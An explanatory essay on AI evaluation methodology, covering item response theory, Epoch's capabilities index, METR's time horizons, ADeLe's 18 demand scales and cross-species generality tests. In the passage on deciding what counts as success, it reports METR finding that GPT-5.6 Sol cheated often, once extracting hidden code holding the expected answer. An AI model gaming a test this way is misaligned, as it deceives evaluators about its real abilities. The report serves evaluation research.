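With a fixed reference group, systems tested later can't change the scale. The tester estimates the difficulties once, publishes them, and uses them to calculate the ability of each new system. If the tester had kept the difficulties from the ten ordinary models, adding copies could not have changed them. The odd model would get an ability of 0, which predicts 80% on the clock and 20% on the product. The tester would see from its real scores of 2% and 98% that a single ability doesn't describe it.

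Items shared between tests, called anchors, help when the tests change as well. Suppose this year's exam and last year's share ten items, and these come out 0.8 units easier in this year's analysis because this year's solvers are better. Adding 0.8 to all of this year's difficulties and abilities puts both exams on one scale. This assumes that the anchors' difficulty relative to the other items has not changed. If AI developers have trained their systems on the anchors, which is likely once the anchors are public, the anchors will look much easier than they should. The correction will then be too large, making the new items look harder, and the new systems more able, than they are.

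Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also suggest calibrating the scale with systems whose ability is known in advance. One earlier study used random forests, programs in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer, and measured their ability by the number of trees.

These methods keep difficulty stable, but someone still has to pick the first group. If a tester had started with ten copies of the odd model, the order of difficulty would have been reversed and just as stable.

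### Predicting the difficulty of an item that nobody has tried

IRT can't estimate a new item's difficulty until several solvers have attempted it. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary regression models to predict an instance's IRT difficulty without those attempts, in fields ranging from data classification to automated reasoning.

Suppose a tester has IRT difficulties for 1,000 multiplications and estimates by regression that difficulty rises by 0.5 with each extra digit. The tester can then predict that a new 12-digit problem is 2 units harder than a new 8-digit one before anyone has tried either. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues start by asking whether a system failed because the instance was hard or for some other reason, and such predictions help to answer that. If a system solves most 12-digit problems but fails an 8-digit one,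 the tester should look for a fault unrelated to length.

The trained regression gives a problem the same difficulty however often the problem occurs. But its estimates depend on the 1,000 problems used to train it and on the solvers who tried them. If none of those problems involved multiplying a long number by 1, the rule about digits would rate a 40-digit number times 1 as very hard, and no result in the data would correct it.

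### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a statistical model of the same kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark from the models' scores. Because it estimates the two together, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2026 model have no useful benchmark in common, they can be compared through models from the years between, which share useful benchmarks with each.

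Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the index has no external unit. This lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, at 167. The 17-point difference means that Astra did better than GPT-5 after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, but it doesn't show what kind of problem Astra can now solve.

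Treating a whole benchmark as one item also makes the index depend partly on the task distribution, because a benchmark's difficulty reflects the mix of questions in it. This is true even if the index doesn't depend on how often testers use each benchmark.

### Using human working time as the scale

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete the tasks that an AI model succeeds at in 50% of attempts.

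METR first times human contractors on its tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI model and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half.

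The AI model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits the curve

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

to the results. Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope of its curve. This is the IRT formula with $\ln h$ as ability and $\ln t$ as difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI model and not to the task. When $t=h$, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from one hour to two.

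A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The time a person takes to complete a task doesn't depend on how often a tester uses the task, but it does depend on whom METR times. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project. An engineer who had worked on the same code for years would be quicker. Practice also makes programmers faster at common jobs, so the measure still depends somewhat on how often tasks occur in working life.

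### Why one horizon can hide another

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The second figure depends on the slope as well as on $h$, as METR (2026) shows in a March note on its statistics:

$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes is nearly eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That gap corresponds to a slope of about 0.58, which means each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope on the original suite that corresponds to a gap of about five times. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of three hours would have an 80% horizon of about 36 minutes, so it would rank below Opus 4.5 for someone who accepts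 a 50% failure rate but above it for someone who accepts only 20%.

Toby Ord also discusses this gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If each minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, success would fall exponentially with task length, and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 fails too many short tasks, and solves too many long ones, for length alone to explain its results. Its characteristic curve, as described earlier, is shallow, which suggests low generality on this scale.

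According to METR, a model with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between solving the same half of the tasks every time and having an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So for many tasks, something other than how long humans take determines whether the model succeeds.

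The fitted slope also makes the 50% horizon sensitive to results on very easy tasks. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the changed results describe a better model, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The few failures on short tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

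Researchers disagree about how far off METR's 80% horizons are. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR compared alternative curves and found that reasonable choices would instead raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible method also allows for variation between tasks of the same length, and for the strongest models its curves are nearly the same as those from a simpler fit. This makes a tenfold error in the average success rates less likely, but it isn't enough to determine the 80% horizon to within a factor of two.

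### The shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) announced the suite, it had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of estimated task times are within a factor of four of the true value, and that 80% of times from a single timed attempt are within a factor of about three. Errors this large tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone has overestimated its time. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

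The margins of error are wide because there are so few tasks. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5's 50% horizon a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite narrowed this to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, with a central estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique from 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the original suite between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached that year. A developer could have raised its model's horizon considerably by improving the model on a handful of these tasks.

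A few tasks can still change a model's estimated horizon a lot on the new suite. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on only those METR had kept private. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public AI research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

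METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Deciding what counts as success has also become a problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's resulting time horizon, METR said, depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. The human times were the same under every treatment, so even with a fixed difficulty scale, testers have to decide which solutions to accept before they can measure what a model can do.

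In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presents new results for public models, so the figures above are no longer its newest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

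### Whether equal steps in human time are equal steps for AI

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks by replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

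On all 12 measures they used, their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the time of GPT-4. So the bend changes estimates of past progress more than estimates for current models. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight beyond the task lengths METR has tested, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could flatten or steepen again.

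They also calculated each model's ability on an IRT scale that had no unit of time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$). METR's chart may therefore mainly show how well models do across the whole suite, with human time as a convenient unit.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the link between the two scales in the other direction, estimating each task's difficulty from AI models' results and converting it to human time. A tester can then predict how long a new task would take a person without timing anyone. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found limits how well this can work on tasks like METR's. If a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are about equally hard for AI, the AI results can't show which one takes a person longer.

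### Whether the horizon depends on METR's choice of tasks

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon in a way that shows where the choice of tasks comes in. In the notation used here, a system's success curve is

$$P_\pi(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim p}\big[\psi(\pi,\mu)\mid t(\mu)=t\big]$$

and the 50% horizon is the time at which it crosses one half. As with characteristic curves in general, the share of short and long tasks in $p$ drops out, but the mix of tasks within each length remains. In practice, the share of short and long tasks also has some effect, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit well everywhere, and it fits best where there are many tasks. METR adds a weighting of its own by counting a family of 16 similar tasks as the equivalent of four unrelated ones.

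The move from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much task selection matters. Most tasks stayed the same, and METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new selection and random variation between runs, and only a small share to its new testing software.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
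| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the first suite and 59 times on the second. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution, and says the exercise taught it the importance of defining the distribution it wants to measure.

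The differences are far larger between fields. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Software, science questions and mathematics contests gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for the best models of the time. Horizons for operating a computer by clicking and typing on screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Clumsy tools may be one reason, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one of these benchmarks. The same AI model could replace an hour or more of a person's programming but only a minute or two of clicking through menus. A horizon for one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the horizon for the other, even though both are measured in minutes of a person's time.

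In some fields, length hardly predicts success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes of video, a figure that reflects the weakness of the trend more than the model's ability. Video length also differs from working time, because a person can skip to the relevant scene. METR leaves out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This is sensible, but it means that METR reports horizons only for fields where time turned out to be a usable measure of difficulty.

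Horizons vary less across fields in how fast they grow than in how long they are. In the same comparison, horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months, and those for computer use grew at a similar rate from a much lower base. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was an exception, doubling about every 20 months. METR has said that its main result was always the long-run trend rather than any single model's horizon, and its own data support that emphasis.

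All of these benchmarks consist of work that a computer can mark, which is also the kind that developers find easiest to train AI models on. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and mostly picks ones that it expects models to master within a year or two. In November 2026, Ramez Naam compared such results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that horizons on this messier work are far shorter, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to using METR's figures to forecast what AI will do in an office, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because two hours of work at OpenAI can involve very different tasks from two hours of work in METR's suite.

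## Difficulty rated by the abilities an instance demands

Human working time places every task on a single scale from short to long, and item response theory likewise gives each instance a single difficulty. A single number can omit differences in the abilities that tasks require. The odd model in the last section, for example, multiplied long numbers well but could hardly ever read a clock. Multiplication and clock-reading require different abilities, so neither is harder for every system.

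Written questions differ in the same way. Naming the capital of Burkina Faso takes one fact and no reasoning, while working out which of three islanders is lying takes mostly reasoning. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an online post, gives the example of AI systems that handle advanced mathematics but may still struggle to play Pokémon.

A tester can deal with this by rating each instance separately on every ability it needs. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026; developed from a 2025 preprint of the same title) presents a method for this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". ADeLe rates each instance on 18 scales, and each rating is called a demand level.

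### Rating one question on 18 scales

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The remaining two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to answer, so it resembles METR's measure. Atypicality is high when the question is unlikely to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests.

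Suppose an exercise contains ten easy additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass the exercise about 60% of the time. In ADeLe, combining the additions raises the volume but not the demand for quantitative reasoning.

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and its levels, with three example questions per level. Level 0 means the question doesn't need the ability, level 3 is an intermediate demand, and the top level, written 5+, covers very high demands and anything above them. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

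Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scales with the Sally–Anne test from psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle with premises such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" may rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

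Most real questions require low levels of many abilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues print all 18 ratings for a question about a population. The question is rated 2 for identifying relevant information, 1 on nine scales (including verbal comprehension and quantitative reasoning), and 0 on the other eight.

The full collection, called a battery, has 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each instance has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. Each also has a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess fails. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

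### A language model as the rater

People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, one person would need 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole battery, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rating. It was given the rubric and could reason in writing before it gave a number.

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 instances for each scale, and three people rated each instance. If the three differed by two levels or more, they discussed the instance until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. The agreement index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ratings, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than random. Agreement among the human raters before discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

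Researchers usually call any value above 0.7 good, but the index is lenient. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differ by exactly one level score about 0.83. Raters could therefore average 0.86 and still often disagree by one level, and each step up in ADeLe is meant to correspond to about ten times fewer people being able to answer. The five human raters also co-wrote the paper, so the test doesn't show that other people would read the rubrics the same way.

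The raters sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest questions, and some couldn't explain their own ratings afterwards. GPT-4o may have a similar problem. It rated how much reasoning each question in OmniMath, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, needs, but it answered only 34% of them correctly. A rater who can't solve a problem may still recognise that it is hard, but will have difficulty deciding whether to rate it a 4 or a 5.

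Other models can do the rating too. Agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, almost as high as for GPT-4o, and 0.74 for the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Reading an ability from a curve

Zhou and colleagues measure each of a model's abilities by drawing a characteristic curve, which plots the model's success rate against the demand level for that ability. They interpret the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half of the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the curve for knowledge of natural sciences crosses 50% at 4.3, so the model should get more than half of the undergraduate-level questions right and fewer than half of the graduate-level ones.

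They calculate this number as the area under the curve, the definition of capability used in earlier sections, and say that this is usually equivalent to the point where the curve crosses 50%. That is true of steep curves. A logistic curve that crosses 50% at 4.3 has an area of 4.31 if its slope is 1, but 5.11 if its slope is 0.3. The area can therefore be noticeably higher than the 50% point for flatter curves, such as those for knowledge of social sciences.

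A physics question may need only level 2 knowledge but level 5 reasoning. A model that fails it may know the physics but reason incorrectly, so the failure shows little about its knowledge. The curve at each level therefore includes only instances on which no other demand exceeds that level. The curve for natural sciences uses 3,785 of the 16,108 instances.

The population question counts towards level 2 of identifying relevant information because none of its ratings is above 2. Two other questions in Zhou and colleagues' example, one about a Baron Todd and one about a 58-year-old man, are also rated 2 on that scale, but they are excluded because each is rated above 2 on at least one other scale.

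A stricter rule would keep only instances that need a single ability, but hardly any exist. Measuring every combination of levels instead would take at least $6^{19}$ instances, or about 600 trillion.

Zhou and colleagues' rule excludes fewer instances as the level rises. At level 5 it excludes none, because 5 is the top of the scale and no other demand can be higher. A question rated 5 for both natural sciences and logical reasoning counts on both curves, so a model that can't do the reasoning will also lose points on the natural sciences curve. The upper end of each curve therefore mixes abilities more than the lower end does.

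The upper end also has few instances. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the best models still solved a fair share of the level 5 instances. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give that assumed point half the total weight. An ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation to questions that the battery doesn't contain. In the preprint, they propose a second rubric that would spread the instances now rated 5+ over levels from 5 to 10 and beyond.

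With those limits, the profiles of the 15 models show that larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They were also better at modelling other minds, which surprised Zhou and colleagues, though only about 300 instances tested this ability.

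### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The same ratings can describe a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, one of the 15 models, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. All four are supposed to test reasoning, so the model could seem to reason very well or very badly depending on the benchmark. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge, which explains why the model did slightly worse on it.

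Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark presented as a measure of some ability. Its demand for that ability should average at least 2 with a standard deviation of at least 1, so that it contains both easy and hard instances. Its average demand for every other ability should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

| Benchmark | Claims to measure | Varies widely in its demand for |
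|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, including finding patient details | Attention and scanning |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention and identifying relevant information |

I wouldn't read this table as a list of failed benchmarks. MedCalcBench's stated aim is to test whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's notes, which sounds a lot like attention and scanning, but Zhou and colleagues count that demand as unintended. A benchmark on which every question needs level 4 quantitative reasoning would also fail their test, because its demand doesn't vary. It couldn't locate a model's limit, but it would still test quantitative reasoning. The more solid finding is that most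 benchmarks mix several demands, so an average score can't show which of them a model failed to meet.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict this from only the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a LLaMA model trained further on the full text of the questions.

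Their main measure was AUROC. Take one question that a model gets right and one that it gets wrong, both at random. The AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates the first as more likely to succeed, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model's average score on a benchmark also gives 0.5, because it makes the same prediction for every question. The averages in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, which give more weight to models with higher scores, are:

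| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | LLaMA trained on the text | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The *Nature* paper reports the same results for the ratings, rounded to 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75. It also compares the predicted chances of success with how often the models succeeded. For example, a model should get 70% of the questions right when the predictor gives each a 70% chance. The average gap was 1 percentage point for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks.

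On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than a language model that had read them, but training with the ratings took only about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The ratings did better on unfamiliar questions, where the other predictors had learned features of the text that no longer helped.

However, the averages hide a difference between reasoning models and others. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826 with the ratings and 0.740 with the trained LLaMA. For o1 it was 0.710 with the ratings and 0.704 with LLaMA, and the gap was less than 0.05 for all six reasoning models, the kind that has since become standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible because a predictor can't learn where a model fails from questions the model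 mostly gets right. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, there is only weak evidence that the ratings predict the performance of today's strongest models better than other methods do.

Prediction may not need all 18 scales. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predicted about as well as the full set, but the *Nature* paper reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The preprint's result suggests that many of the other scales add little to prediction, though they may still help to explain a failure.

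Other researchers have used such ratings to choose test questions. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects a small part of a benchmark based on the demands of its questions and estimates a model's full score from that part. The selection doesn't require earlier models' results, so it works on a benchmark that no model has been tested on. Researchers have also proposed using demand ratings to decide which models count as general-purpose under European law. Much of the published case for ADeLe still comes from the people who built it, including the online post about Pokémon, whose writer says they are a secondary author of the preprint.

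### Whether the levels depend on a population

Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe's demand levels and abilities are "completely independent of other tasks and AI systems, now or in the future". Item response theory doesn't provide this independence, as the copies of the odd model showed. Adding new models to ADeLe doesn't change the existing ratings, and each model's abilities depend only on its own results. An instance can also have a demand level even if no model has solved it.

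As with other characteristic curves, adding hard questions doesn't lower a model's ability. If a tester added the 699 level-5 natural science instances another 500 times, Llama-3.1-405B's average would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

That example repeats the same instances, and new ones could change the curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of the level 4 science questions that need little reasoning and 40% of those that also need level 4 reasoning. If the battery has equal numbers of both, the model succeeds on 60% at level 4. If nine in ten need the reasoning, it succeeds on 44%, and its ability drops below 4. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their way of selecting instances makes the results depend on how the demands combine in the battery. Having 18 scales therefore doesn't remove the earlier problem of choosing among instances of equal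 difficulty.

Atypicality depends on a distribution because it measures how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere. If a rare puzzle becomes popular online, its atypicality should fall, even though the puzzle hasn't changed. This makes the scale useful for spotting answers a model may have memorised. But it also means one of the 18 ratings fails the condition $h_p(\mu)=h_q(\mu)$ when $p$ and $q$ describe how often people meet the question.

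The rubric for everyday knowledge refers to what most people in a given society know, so a question about cricket might be rated 1 in India and 3 in Finland. The levels on all 18 scales are defined relative to a human population, though no AI model's results affect them.

### Tying each level to a share of humanity

A 4 for attention and a 4 for logical reasoning are comparable only if they mean the same thing in some common unit. Zhou and colleagues chose rarity among people. An instance is at level $l$ if at least 95% of random samples of $10^l$ people would contain someone who answers it correctly. The paper asks for the highest such $l$, but it must mean the lowest, since a larger sample is always more likely to contain a correct answer. If a share $p$ of people can answer, the condition is

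$$1-(1-p)^{10^l}\ge 0.95$$

This requires about 26% of people at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 3 in 100,000 at level 5.

Nobody has tested the levels this way. Checking a single level 5 question would take more than one sample of 100,000 people, because if exactly one person in 100,000 can answer, about 37% of samples of that size contain nobody who can. For the knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues used statistics on how many people reach each stage of education to estimate that roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$. They applied this as a rule of thumb to the other scales. They also considered generating puzzles with more and more steps, but each kind of puzzle would have had its own unit.

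Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check the rule using questions and results from tests people had already taken, including the school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR. Six of the paper's fourteen authors also worked on ADeLe. The researchers told a language model who had taken each test and how many had answered correctly, then asked it to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

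Nobody knows the true success rate for the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the success rate of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.92 and 0.98. The group's own rate, unadjusted, had a larger average error of about 7 points and a correlation of 0.95.

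On TIMSS, the models' estimates correlated less well with the true rates (0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted rates did (about 0.83). TIMSS covers dozens of countries, so it is closer than ICAR to the problem that Romero and colleagues want to solve. Using schoolchildren's results to estimate how all the adults in the world would do is harder still.

They went on to estimate how quickly success becomes rarer on each scale. ADeLe assumes a factor of 10 per level, which makes a level 5 question 10,000 times rarer to solve than a level 1 question. The estimates were very different:

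| Scale | Factor per level | From level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 84,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 700 |
| Comprehension and expression; spatial reasoning | about 1 | about 1 |

A factor of 1 means that people found questions that demand a lot of comprehension about as easy as questions that demand little. Questions at higher levels for modelling other minds even appeared easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few examples.

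The choice of questions may account for some of this. Examiners seldom set a question that only one pupil in 1,000 can answer, because they would learn almost nothing from it about the rest. If a question in a school test is rated 4 for comprehension, it is probably one of the easier 4s, and the scale will look flatter than it is. Given this and the results on TIMSS, I wouldn't rely on any single factor in the table. But the range from 1 to 32 is too wide to support the assumption that one factor fits every scale.

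The zero point is also unsettled. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 4 by the rule in the *Nature* paper, 3.5 by Romero and colleagues' formula for the original ADeLe scale, and 3 by their own refined formula. The choice of zero point affects the ratios between levels, which Zhou and colleagues want to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. A question that one person in a million can answer is at level 7, 6.5 or 6 by the same three rules, and it is twice as demanding as the first question only under the third rule.

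Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels up or down and writing harder questions for the scales that are too flat. Until someone makes these changes and tests the revised scales on people, a model with an ability of 4 in comprehension and 3 in attention isn't necessarily better at comprehension than at attention by human standards. Comparing two models on the same scale is safer, because a model that succeeds more often at every level of attention has the higher ability whatever the levels mean for people.

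## Whether one order of difficulty holds for people, animals and machines

A difficulty scale can measure how far a system gets only if the system succeeds less often as difficulty rises. A scale may meet this condition for people but not for rats or language models. The definitions of Levin's $Kt$, METR's human times and ADeLe's demand levels don't guarantee that every kind of solver will find the same instances hard.

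When a system fails easy instances and solves hard ones, the order of difficulty may be wrong for that system, or the system may lack generality. Most people would say that a calculator that could multiply only even numbers lacked generality. The two explanations are harder to tell apart for an animal or a neural network, because nobody knows in advance what should be easy for it.

### Tests on people, rats and simple programs

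The 2021 paper that introduced the generality formula also applied it to existing tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated each participant's normalised generality, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when success doesn't depend on difficulty. In five of the tests, the difficulty came from the items and not from anyone's results:

| Test | Participants | Source of difficulty | Average normalised generality |
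|---|---|---|---|
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 |
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people | $Kt$ | 0.45 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | Distortion of the picture | 0.54 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classification programs | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 |

In Elithorn's mazes, a person has to find the route through a lattice that collects the most yellow dots. Each participant tried 23 mazes, with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41. An average of 0.31 is a weak tendency. For a person who solves half the mazes, it corresponds to a success rate that falls steadily from 73% on the easiest to 27% on the hardest.

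About 13% of the participants had negative generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have followed special strategies, such as staying near the middle of the maze. But chance could explain many of these cases. With 23 evenly spaced mazes, about 8% of people with the curve just described would seem to do better on harder mazes by luck alone.

The letter series support a shared order more strongly. In 20 of the 35 series the task was to find the next letter, and in the other 15 it was to find a missing one. Nobody used human results to calculate $Kt$, yet people's success fell more clearly than in the mazes as $Kt$ rose. On the same straight-line assumption, 0.45 corresponds to a fall from 84% to 16%.

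Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked at how 12 programs did on these series. Two that searched for arithmetic progressions had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern and missed simpler ones that didn't. A third program, MagicHaskeller, writes short programs from examples, and its developer hadn't designed it for letter series. It was roughly as capable and as general as a typical person. So at least one machine followed the order about as well as people do, which suggests that the other two lacked generality. But one program is weak evidence about machines in general.

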